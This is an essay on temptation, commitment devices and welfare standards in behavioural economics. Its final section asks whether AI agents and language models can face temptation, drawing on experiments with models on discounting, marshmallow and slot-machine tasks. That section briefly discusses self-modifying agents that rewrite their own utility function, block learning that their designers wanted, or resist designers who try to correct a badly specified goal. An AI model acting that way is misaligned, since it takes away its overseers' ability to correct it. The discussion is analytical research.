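Naivete reduces demand further. If she expects her future β to be 0.85, she thinks being free to wait will cost her about $20.70, so she would pay at most 72 cents for the deadline. In fact she will wait too long, at an average cost of about $28. The deadline is worth more than $8 to her, but an experimenter charging one dollar would record no demand for it.

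We can infer little about how strongly someone is tempted from their refusal to commit. This result depends on the parameter values, and Laibson describes demand for commitment as a special case, though people may still want devices that are free or nearly free.

### Shoppers who keep to their orders

If tempted people often refuse commitment, those who accept it may not be the ones who have the most trouble keeping to a plan. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) observed people who accepted commitment and people who refused it, using a grocery delivery programme in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The 389 customers, who did not know they were in an experiment, ordered from a list of 20 foods a week ahead. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly let them exchange up to four items. They could have ordered any of the resulting baskets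 in advance.

When nobody could commit, 46% of customers exchanged something in their orders. Their new baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Before a later delivery, customers could commit by giving up the chance to make exchanges, and 53% did. Of those who had made exchanges earlier, 44% committed, compared with 60% of those who had kept to their orders. Roughly three in five of those who committed had therefore made no exchanges earlier. Offering the commitment had no statistically detectable effect on the food people ended up with.

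Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems may be less aware of them. That would fit the pattern, but so would self-control that takes effort. Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter, who resists the fish with effort, would count as a consistent customer who wants commitment. A customer who felt no temptation might also commit, just to get the delivery over with. The experiment did not measure how hard it was to refuse an exchange, so it can't separate these explanations.

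*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) looked more closely at what people did before they could commit. In three weekly sessions at a German college canteen, 73 students chose lunches for the same day and for the following week, and each time they ate one of their choices, drawn at random. In the second session, they could give up the right to choose again on the day of the third.

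Students who committed had already been balancing their meals. On the day, they chose less healthy main courses than they had planned, but healthier desserts. Students who did not commit did not balance their meals this way, and showed present bias within single categories of food. Danzer and Zeidler conclude that the first group controls itself by whatever means are available, and uses an external commitment when offered one. However, the sample is small, and a student who takes fruit after a heavy lunch may just be full. Across all 73 students, the healthiness of whole meals did not change significantly between advance and same-day choices.

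The students also divided money between dates. Their consistency about money did not predict their consistency about food, so experiments like Casari's may not identify the people who struggle with temptation at lunch.

### Eighty dollars for staying away from the gym

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested for mistakes by offering people opposite commitments. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could take $80 for certain, or $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to make oneself exercise. Almost half (49%) chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose it, and when it was 16, 32% did.

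Many of the members also chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose these contracts. Nearly half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold. A few people may exercise too much, but that is no reason to want both contracts, since at the 12-visit threshold one penalizes going 11 times and the other penalizes going 12.

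Misreading the contracts does not seem to explain these choices. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the "more" target and less likely to meet the "fewer" target, and this also held among those who chose both contracts. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks reduced demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%.

Random error can produce much of the apparent demand for a commitment contract because so few people may want one. Suppose 5% of people want the contract, and everyone has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option. Then 4.5% of people want the contract and take it, while 9.5% take it by mistake. The experimenter observes take-up of 14%, about two thirds of which is error.

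The same thing happens when people misjudge how much a contract is worth. Suppose it would make each person $10 worse off, but half of them overestimate its value by $15 and the other half underestimate it by $15. The average estimate is correct, but half the people think the contract is worth $5, so they accept it and would even pay $4 for it. People who are willing to pay a small price for a contract are therefore not indifferent to it, but they may still be wrong about its value. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, demand collapsed at a price of 25 cents, as one would expect if the commitment was worth almost nothing to most subjects and their errors were small.

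In the gym study, people who accepted one contract were more likely to accept its opposite, a pattern that purely independent errors would not produce. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people may like saying yes to offers or feel pressure to do so, and that others may be worse than average at valuing contracts, which makes them more likely to accept any bad one.

Subtracting the people who chose both contracts from those who chose the first doesn't give the number who genuinely wanted to commit. Some who chose both may have really wanted to exercise more and been wrong only about the second contract, and some who chose only the first may have done so by mistake.

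### Asking for a value instead of a yes

Carrera and colleagues therefore measured the wish to change one's behaviour in another way, by asking members how often they would go if they earned a given amount per visit and how much that offer was worth to them. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times and the payment rises by one cent a visit. If she is content with how often she will go, the increase is worth 8 cents to her. If she values it at more, the excess is what she would pay to make herself go more often.

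Random errors can make this measure too low as well as too high, so they tend to cancel out in the average. They don't tend to cancel out with a yes-or-no offer. Nor do they when people can state only how much they would pay for a commitment, because this cuts off the negative errors at zero.

On average, members would pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit they could get themselves to make. The lower figure leaves out the first dollar of payment per visit, which people seem to have overvalued just because it was an incentive. So at least some members foresaw a self-control problem, but their choices of contract hardly reflected it. A member whose measured wish to change was one standard deviation higher was only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a contract for more visits. Members who chose the "more" contract and rejected the "fewer" one did not have a stronger wish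 to change either.

Members forecast an average of 11.5 visits without any payment, but those who received no payment went 7.2 times. The clearest evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers showed some members, chosen at random, their own past attendance and told them that earlier participants had overestimated theirs by one visit a week. This raised the measured wish to change but lowered take-up of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. Laibson's argument helps explain the drop. A member who has become more realistic about herself sees a greater risk of missing the target and losing the $80.

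Of those who chose a contract for more visits, 35% missed the target, much as many of John's savers defaulted on their contracts. In one wave of the study, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract whether or not they had wanted it. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not, so people who turned the contract down would apparently have responded to it at least as much as those who accepted it.

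### Two snacks and seven menus

*When choice matters* (Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez, 2026) also reports high demand for commitment in an experiment in Peru. Participants were due to have a blood test the next day. They could fix their choice of post-test snack in advance or choose on the spot, and 68.5% wanted to fix it. Explaining the reasons for committing in advance made no significant difference.

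Some participants had committed to an unhealthy snack, which is hard to explain as a defence against junk food. The researchers then overrode the decisions of a randomly chosen group. Having to choose on the spot led to fewer healthy choices among people who had committed to a healthy snack, and more among those who had committed to an unhealthy one.

Unstable preferences could produce both results, even though the first looks like temptation. Anyone who changes their choice has to move to the other kind of snack, so if people occasionally changed their minds at random, some would switch from healthy to unhealthy and others from unhealthy to healthy. In the grocery experiment, however, the baskets became less healthy overall, which random switching alone would not explain.

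Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found take-up rates for commitment from 11% to 93%. Rates tended to be highest when researchers asked people to rank menus, as in Toussaert's story experiment, and lowest when they asked for monetary values. But the studies also differed in what they offered and to whom, so the method may not be the cause.

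They designed an experiment to isolate it. Participants would take up a five-day challenge to limit meat and carbohydrates and compare seven versions of a food-ordering website that differed only in the kinds of meals on offer. Each person would rank the versions, put a monetary value on them and choose between pairs, then repeat all three tasks. Half the participants would later order five meals from one of the versions, so their answers had consequences.

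Suchy and Toussaert's design lets participants prefer a smaller menu in one comparison and a larger one in another, or be indifferent. It also compares their answers with random choices and with experts' predictions. According to the trial registry, the two researchers aimed for 200 participants and finished the fieldwork in November 2024. Only the registered design is public, so we don't yet know how many people would give the same answer twice.

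## Which ranking should count for welfare

A canteen manager who knew the dieter's u and v exactly might still not know how to help her. She orders the burger from the menu {salad, burger}. He could leave her alone, persuade her to order the salad while the burger is still on offer, or remove the burger before she arrives.

If only her commitment ranking of what she eats matters, persuading her to order the salad and removing the burger are equally good, since she eats a salad worth 4 either way. If her menu ranking counts, removing the burger raises her utility from 1 to 4, but persuading her lowers it to 0 because she has to resist the burger. If welfare is judged by what she orders at lunch, he should leave her alone.

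### Letting her choice of menu decide

Gul and Pesendorfer hold that if a person chooses one policy over another, she is better off with the one she chose. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), they deny that economics needs a "true utility" in addition to the utility that describes choices. On this view, the dieter's choice of menu is the standard for her welfare.

One advantage is that every claim about welfare can be tested against people's choices. If a model implies that smokers would gain from a higher cigarette tax but smokers vote against it, Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that the model is wrong about them. They contrast this with Gruber and Kőszegi's finding that high cigarette taxes would make smokers better off, judged by the preferences they had at the start. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this earlier self is "long dead" by the time the tax arrives, and that the smokers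 who are alive then may oppose it.

Gul and Pesendorfer's own standard gives different answers at different times. In the morning, the dieter would vote to ban the burger from today's menu. At lunchtime she would vote to keep it, because a ban would mean giving up a burger she could have right away, which is the same temptation she faces when she orders. Gul and Pesendorfer accept both answers. A planner who always followed her morning preferences would approve the ban even at lunchtime, against her vote, while one who required her morning and lunchtime selves to agree would reject it even in the morning, when she wants it.

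Noor argues that temptation can affect even the choice between menus. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer's rule may treat a smoker's craving as a considered judgment against the tax.

### If the selves disagree

On the multiple-selves view, a policy is an improvement only if the dieter's morning self and lunchtime self both gain. This standard avoids deciding which self is right, but it almost never justifies removing an option that one of them would take.

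Rasmusen (2012) tries to extend the approach by letting selves compensate each other. A smoking ban could pass if the future self gained enough to make up for the present self's loss. Rasmusen concedes that this depends on whether the future self controls enough income to pay and whether the present self would accept extra consumption now at the future self's expense.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out another weakness. Economists who use this standard usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Saving everything for the last day of life then always counts as optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan would leave the last self worse off. Economists can't test this assumption because people can't choose their past consumption.

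Many behavioural economists give priority to the long-run view instead. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, they judge welfare as if β were 1, because a person's selves agree about trade-offs between future dates and each departs from that agreement only when its own present is involved. Choices made in advance are also free of the craving that seems to cause these departures.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that one could equally argue that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualise it too much from a distance. Asking the dieter which of her choices to respect doesn't help, because she would have to answer before lunch. Her answer would be another choice made at a distance, and the dispute is over whether such choices should count. Asking her which answer to respect would raise the same problem.

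### Respecting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose to rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The dieter never chooses fish when she could have salad, whether she commits in the morning or orders at lunchtime, so salad ranks above fish. She prefers both to the burger in the morning but prefers the burger to both at lunchtime, so the burger is not ranked against either. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without overruling some choice.

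This standard can leave a great deal unsettled. Take someone with a β of 0.95 and no other discounting, who can have 100 units of utility in 30 days or a smaller amount today. If this is her only decision, she waits unless today's amount is above 95. Now suppose she gets a new offer every day. On the day before the 100 arrives, she would take anything above 95. Foreseeing this, she would take a little over 90 the day before that, and the amount she would accept keeps falling with each earlier day, until it reaches 22 today. Because she sometimes chooses 22 when she could have had 100, the standard doesn't rank the 100 against 22 today, or against any amount between 22 and 95. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with periods as short as a day, their standard may settle questions about brief procrastination but not about retirement.

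One suggested way to narrow the evidence is to ignore decisions made in steps and keep only plans made all at once. For an ordinary lifetime budget, the only optimal plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. Her later selves' preferences don't change this, because we don't know how those selves feel about the past. For any other plan, they could have feelings about the past that would make them all prefer the first self's favourite. If the first period is short, the result is close to the long-run view.

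Another approach is to discard choices in which people misperceived their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel extend this reasoning to addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when familiar cues are present. It is harder to apply to the dieter, who knows what a burger is and what it will do for her. Unless her craving distorts her forecast in a similar way, her lunch order still counts.

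### A rational agent inside the dieter

Sunstein and Thaler define mistakes more broadly, as decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this definition models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that economists who try to recover that agent's preferences do not explain how it thinks or why its preferences would be consistent.

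Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for the following week. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Present hunger is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but as Infante and colleagues say, we can't tell from the inconsistency whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice. The experiment also weakens the case for the long-run view, since appetite affected the workers' choices even a week ahead.

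Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. A household that buys electricity from one supplier when another sells the same electricity for less is presumably making a mistake. This judgment relies on an objective ranking by price, and there is no similar ranking of apples and Mars bars. A two-year-old's wish for chocolate is not a mistake either, even if a parent is right to limit it.

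A defender of the menu ranking can answer that it doesn't require an inner agent. The woman who books the salad bar is the same woman who would order the burger, and she has chosen between the two preferences herself by paying to avoid the burger. That is a good reason to let her have the restriction she books, but a weaker reason to impose it when she hasn't asked, because her morning choice is also made in a particular context and giving it priority requires an argument.

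Thoma (2020) describes an anti-paternalist ideal on which economists should override a person's own views about what she wants only for the sake of others. With the dieter, they first have to decide which views are hers. The choice of standard affects even simple cases:

| Standard | Remove the fish from {salad, fish} | Remove the burger from {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|
| Her menu ranking | Gain of 1 | Gain of 3 |
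| Both selves must gain | No change | Not an improvement |
| Commitment ranking of what she eats | No change | Gain of 3 |
| Choices among dishes that never conflict | No change | Unranked |

The last row rests on the assumption that only the dish matters about a lunch. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst decide what an outcome includes. If the analyst treats "salad after refusing fish" as a different outcome from plain salad, removing the fish can count as an improvement by their standard too.

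### Bans, and taxes that change the wrong thing

Banning fish gains the dieter one unit even though she would have refused the fish anyway, and only the menu ranking reflects that gain. A tax on fish could leave her no better or worse off. She wouldn't pay it, because she wasn't going to buy fish, and if the fish tempted her as much as before, she would still have to resist it.

With the burger, a tax can even do harm. Suppose it takes 1.5 units off the burger's u, because she will have less money later, but doesn't make the burger any less tempting. Her u + v for the burger falls from 5 to 3.5, so she orders the salad. She now incurs a self-control cost of 4, which leaves her with nothing. If she also felt the price at the counter, so that v fell by 1.5 as well, resisting would cost 2.5:

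| Policy for {salad, burger} | She orders | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Burger | 1 |
| Tax that lowers only u | Salad | 0 |
| Tax that lowers u and v | Salad | 1.5 |
| Ban on burgers | Salad | 4 |

An observer who counted salads would think all three policies worked equally well. If the tax lowers v too, raising the tax to 4 units makes the burger no more tempting than the salad, and the tax is as good for her as the ban. So the case against taxes depends on how much a price reduces temptation, which an observer may not be able to infer from her lunch orders alone.

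Toussaert concludes that if tempted people rarely give in, taxes and subsidies will do little for them, because these policies work by changing behaviour. But a cap on consumption may help even those who would have stayed below it. Toussaert also notes that in Krusell and colleagues' model, subsidising saving is effective only when self-control is low.

Bans can also harm other people who eat in the canteen. Suppose some customers are not tempted and value fish at 4 and salad at 2. Removing the fish makes each of them 2 units worse off and each dieter 1 unit better off. If we can compare their utilities at all, the ban does more good than harm only when more than two thirds of the customers are like the dieter.

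### Limits for savers whose needs change

The same conflict can arise within one person, when she expects to be tempted but doesn't know what she will need. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider someone who will divide her money between spending and saving. She will learn how urgently she needs to spend, but nobody else can verify it, so she can't rely on a contract that lets her spend more only when she needs to. The best she can do is choose in advance which divisions of the money to allow.

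For a small example, let her have $100 and logarithmic utility. Current spending will matter either 0.8 or 1.2 times as much as saving, with equal probability. If she could trust herself, she would spend $44 when the need is low and $55 when it is high. When the time comes, she will multiply the value of saving by β:

| β | Spends if left free (low need, high need) | Best amounts to allow |
|---|---|---|
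| 0.9 | $47, $57 | $44 or $55 |
| 0.7 | $53, $63 | $49 or $58 |
| 0.5 | $62, $71 | $50 only |

With mild temptation, she can allow exactly the two amounts she wants, because they are far enough apart that she won't claim a high need when she has a low one. With a β of 0.7, she would take the $55 every time, so she has to raise the larger amount until it no longer attracts her when her need is low, and raise the smaller one too. With a β of 0.5, keeping the two cases apart would require too much spending in both, so she does better to give up flexibility altogether. Amador and colleagues show that this happens whenever β is no higher than the ratio of the low need to the high one, which is two thirds here.

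Now suppose her need can take any value from 0.8 to 1.2, all equally likely, and β is 0.9. The best rule requires her to save at least $48 and otherwise lets her choose. Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum of this kind when needs vary continuously within limits. Once her need exceeds 1.08, she wants to spend more than she would have approved in advance even for a need of 1.2, since 1.08 ÷ 0.9 = 1.2. There is no reason to allow this, and the best limit is stricter still, binding from a need of about 0.98. If β were 0.7, the best minimum would be $50, and it would bind whatever her need.

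A minimum alone is not always enough. One could also forbid a middle range of spending, say between $45 and $47, so that she has to choose one end or the other. This helps when her need is low enough that she chooses $45 and hurts when she chooses $47, so the ban is worthwhile only if lower needs are much more common than slightly higher ones. A plain minimum is best exactly when, for all needs below the point where the minimum binds, a 1% higher need is at most about (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent less likely. This limit is 11% when β is 0.9 and 3% when it is 0.5, so a plain minimum is most likely to be enough when temptation is mild.

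Amador and colleagues extend these results, with an adjusted condition, to people who can resist temptation, but only with effort. For them, the limit also helps by removing some of the temptation. A saver may not need a government to impose the limit, because she can put $48 into an account she can't touch until later. The same trade-off arises for governments tempted to overspend. Halac and Yared study this case when economic shocks persist from one period to the next.

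None of this settles whose ranking should count. The calculation uses the saver's advance preferences as the goal, but Amador and colleagues observe that it would be the same for a paternalist who disagreed with her about how much to save.

### Policy when people choose commitments by mistake

The gym members who accepted opposite contracts showed that some advance choices are errors, which matters if her advance choice is the standard. Infante and colleagues' test for a bad electricity tariff can't identify these errors, because a commitment contract with a penalty is worse in money terms even for someone who is right to want it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest dropping choices based on a misunderstanding, but this requires evidence of who misunderstood, and the gym study's comprehension checks provided little.

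Take-up is therefore a poor guide to whether people need a commitment contract or whether it should be subsidised. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) adds that private institutions already restrict people a great deal, for example through mandatory retirement benefits, without advertising it. Someone who looked only for products sold as commitments would miss most of the restrictions people live with.

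Assigning a restriction at random shows how it affects behaviour, without relying on anyone's judgment of its value. But such a trial would not detect the dieter's benefit from having fish taken off the menu, since she orders salad either way. Measuring that benefit requires asking people how much they value menus, and their answers contain the errors that the trial was meant to avoid. A policymaker needs both kinds of evidence, and should trust average valuations more than counts of how many people said yes to a restriction.

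In the meantime, it makes sense to prefer restrictions that do little harm when applied to the wrong person. For example, a saver with the same range of needs but no temptation would run into the $48 minimum about 27% of the time, and would never have to save more than about $2.40 beyond what she wanted. For voluntary commitments, a notice period could protect people who signed up by mistake by letting them leave after, say, a week. If temptation fades with distance, the delay would also make people less likely to leave just because of a craving.

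## Whether an artificial agent can face temptation in this sense

We infer the dieter's temptation from the restaurant she books. A program can also choose between sets of future options, so we can apply the same test to it without first settling whether it feels anything. An artificial agent is tempted in this sense if it strictly prefers a menu with an option removed to the full menu, for some reason other than regret, the effort of thinking or another party's reaction.

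A program that merely takes a forbidden option doesn't meet this condition, because it may simply prefer that option.

### Programs that can rewrite their goals

A program that maximizes a fixed expected utility never meets the condition, because an extra option can't lower the highest utility on a menu. But some programs might be able to change their own goals, and that option looks worth giving something up to remove. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that is rewarded for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

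Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so it gains by changing its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the change is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but doesn't realise that the change would affect its later moves. It is indifferent to the change, and might ruin its play by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function, predicts its later moves correctly, and leaves its goal alone because a player satisfied with every position would win fewer games.

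Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

None of the three agents would pay to have the bug fixed. The hedonistic agent wants to use the bug, the ignorant one thinks the bug makes no difference, and the realistic one knows it won't use the bug. The ignorant agent is like a naive dieter, because the fix might protect it but it sees no reason to pay for it.

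These results assume a constant discount rate and a utility function that only the agent itself can change. Everitt and colleagues mention as an exception that a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn if its utility function will change as it learns. Like Strotz's planner, this agent expects to choose by a different standard later and judges those choices by its present standard.

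### Impatient planners on a graph

Inconsistent discounting can also make a program want fewer options. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, model a task as a graph. The planner moves from a start to a goal along edges that have costs or rewards, and the edges leaving each point are the planner's menu there. The planner multiplies the cost or reward of its next step by b, a number above 1, and leaves the values of later steps unchanged, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/b. The paper is about human planning, but a program that overweighted its next step would behave the same way.

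If the graph has only costs, a sophisticated planner's total cost is at most b times that of the lowest-cost route, because it could always step onto that route and it overweights only the next step. A naive planner's total cost can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

With rewards, sophistication can be a handicap. Suppose b is 2 and the planner can stop on any of five days, with a larger reward each day:

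| Day | Reward for stopping | Its weight on that day | Reward for stopping a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 7.22 | 6.86 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 13.72 | 13.03 |
| 5 | 13.03 | 26.06 | – |

On day 4 the planner would stop, because stopping is worth 13.72 to it and waiting is worth 13.03. On day 3 it foresees this, so it compares 7.22 for stopping with 6.86 for waiting until day 4, and stops too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so it stops on day 1 with a reward of 1. A naive planner keeps expecting to wait until day 5, but stops on day 4 and gets 6.86.

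Without the edge that lets the planner stop on day 4, waiting on day 3 leads to 13.03, so the sophisticated planner waits from the start and collects the full reward. Choosing between the two graphs a day before the task began, it would value the original at 1 and the smaller one at 13.03. It would accept a cost of up to about 6 to delete the edge, even if that cost were immediate and so counted double.

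Deleting edges helps in every graph of this kind, though the general guarantee is weak. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for any k above 2, one can delete at most a fraction 2/k of the edges in a graph with n points (where n is larger than b) and leave the planner with at least 1/nᵏ of the best possible reward. With 100 points and k = 10, one can guarantee at least 1/10²⁰ of that reward by deleting at most a fifth of the edges. Without deletions, a planner with b = 2 could end up with about 1/10²⁹ of it.

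A larger prize can create a new temptation. Suppose a planner with a b of 2 can start a job at a cost of 3. Finishing it costs 3 the next day or 5 the day after. If the prize is 9, the planner starts, because it knows it would never finish late, when the cost of 5 would count as 10, more than the prize. If the prize is 10, finishing late becomes just worthwhile, so the planner would put the job off on the second day. At the start, the job then counts as costing 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, which is more than the prize, so the planner never begins. Without the option of putting the job off, it would finish at a total cost of 6, for a net gain of 4.

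The temptation these planners face is always overwhelming, since deleting an edge that a planner would never take from that point changes nothing.

### Goals that change with training or input

A language model's goals are not written down in one place, and developers and users can shift them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the risk attitudes of twelve models from their choices between investments. They then trained one model further to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) changed a small model's attitude to time by adding a vector to its internal activity while it was running. This raised the odds that it favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one by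 a factor of about 3.4.

A system that foresees that retraining or some input may change its goals, but still judges outcomes by its present ones, is in the position of Strotz's planner. It has a reason to remove options that would attract it after the change.

One could object that the retrained system is a different agent, so the earlier system is like the mother choosing a restaurant for her son. The earlier system would rank menus the same way whether or not the two are the same agent.

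A developer who blocks a website or removes a tool is restricting the system's menu, which reveals the developer's ranking, not the system's. Self-binding requires the system itself to choose the smaller menu when it could have had the larger one. That choice can conflict with the designers' aims, as when an agent stops itself from learning and so blocks a change they wanted. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal.

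Existing proposals for machine commitments mostly serve purposes other than resisting temptation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends commitment devices to help agents cooperate, and notes that a user could get around some of them by shutting the agent down. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate contracts with each other. An agent that signs one is trying to influence the other party, like Schelling's buyer, so its signature isn't evidence of temptation.

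### What could count as effort

A system faces resistible temptation only if an option makes the menu worse for the system even though the system refuses it. A change of goals alone does not meet this condition. It could be met if refusing takes extra computation, or if the system does its chosen task less well while the other option is available.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Overwhelmed by Choice* that language models became less accurate at picking the one right answer as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 160. Adding irrelevant text did not have the same effect. The wrong answers did not become more attractive, since their scores stayed fairly stable while the right answer's score collapsed. This looks like choice overload. Having a model compare candidates in small groups, or in several different orders, relieved it, raising accuracy with 160 candidates by about 20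 percentage points.

Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment that was worse in every respect than one of the original two sometimes changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. Still, it is hard to call such an option tempting.

A better test would keep the number of options fixed and vary only how attractive the refused one is. The options that hurt performance most when refused should also be the ones the system takes when it has weaker reasons to refuse. If the system would also give something up to have those options removed, it would behave as though it had a self-control cost, whether or not it felt any strain.

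### Marshmallows and slot machines

Several experiments have measured how language models trade off time and money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared $1,000 now with larger sums up to 60 months later. It found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and that the fit improved in larger models. An agent that applies a hyperbolic curve afresh at every date will reverse some of its plans. In *EconEvals* (2025), 16 models chose for a user between $100 now and more money later. Their choices implied annual interest rates between 3.8% and 11.4%, and all but one model were fairly consistent. But the earlier payment was immediate in both experiments, so neither could show a reversal, which would require asking again with both payments delayed.

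Other results are harder to interpret as preferences of any kind. *Artificial Finance* (2025) estimated a median β of 1.13 for Gemini, which would mean it gives the future too much weight. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not fit any normal pattern of discounting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first payment would meet. About half the time, one small model chose the larger sum, which would come too late, while the best commercial models were right in 95% to 100% of cases. Impatience can't explain choosing the later payment, which is a mistake in reasoning.

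Two experiments adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran their version 84,540 times with eight models. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one point and stop, or wait. If it waited to the end, it got two points. Models took the single point in 14,025 runs, about one in six.

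In Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, one model gave in and ate the marshmallow in 24% of 19,200 runs, but the instructions produced much of the apparent temptation. At any given step, the odds of eating were 66 times higher if the prompt told the model it was a child rather than an adult. When the prompts mentioned neither age nor a liking for sweets, almost every run lasted to the end. A model that eats the marshmallow after reading that it is a child who craves sweets may just be following the role it was given. Making the model question itself before each choice raised the odds of giving in by 42%.

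Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, came closer to comparing menus. Models started with $100 and could stop playing a slot machine at any time. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so on average they lost 10% of what they bet. One model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, played under four rules:

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
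| Stake $70 every round | 2% |
| Choose a stake up to $70 once and keep it | 5% |
| Choose a new stake up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Choose a new stake up to $100 every round | 80% |

The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Fixing the stake would therefore have protected its money. The researchers assigned the rules, however, so we don't know whether the model would have chosen a fixed stake.

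None of these experiments requires a model to rank menus, and no published experiment seems to do so. Safety tests that "tempt" a model with a forbidden shortcut have the same limitation, because they record only its choice from a menu.

### Asking a model which menu it wants

Toussaert's three-menu design would suit the slot machine. Before the game, the model would rank three arrangements: leaving with its $100, having to play ten rounds, or choosing between the two once the machine is in front of it. The lottery over menus and the small price for a strict preference could stay the same as for human subjects. The model would also predict what another copy of itself would choose if it had both options.

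Researchers could check that prediction far better than they can with people, by running thousands of copies from the same starting point. If 30% of the copies played, the researchers could offer the model a lottery with a 30% chance of having to play and a 70% chance of leaving. If the model forecasts correctly and prefers the lottery to choosing freely, that would point to a self-control cost, as in Dekel and Lipman's test.

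The ranking would need several checks. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the list can change how a model values it, so researchers should vary the order. They could also offer opposite commitments, as in the gym study, to identify models that accept any restriction. Training that rewarded answers evaluators like might lead a model to request restrictions, which would be a response to another party. Its training data also includes a great deal about Ulysses and savings plans, so it might recommend commitment because people do.

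A model's demand for commitment would be more convincing if it were stronger in models that stood to lose more. In another comparison by Lee and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 82% of games when it could change its stake, and Gemma-2-9B in 15%. If both models correctly predicted how they would play and preferred to keep their money, LLaMA should pay more for a fixed stake. If it paid nothing, its prediction about the other copies would help to show whether it was naive or preferred to gamble.
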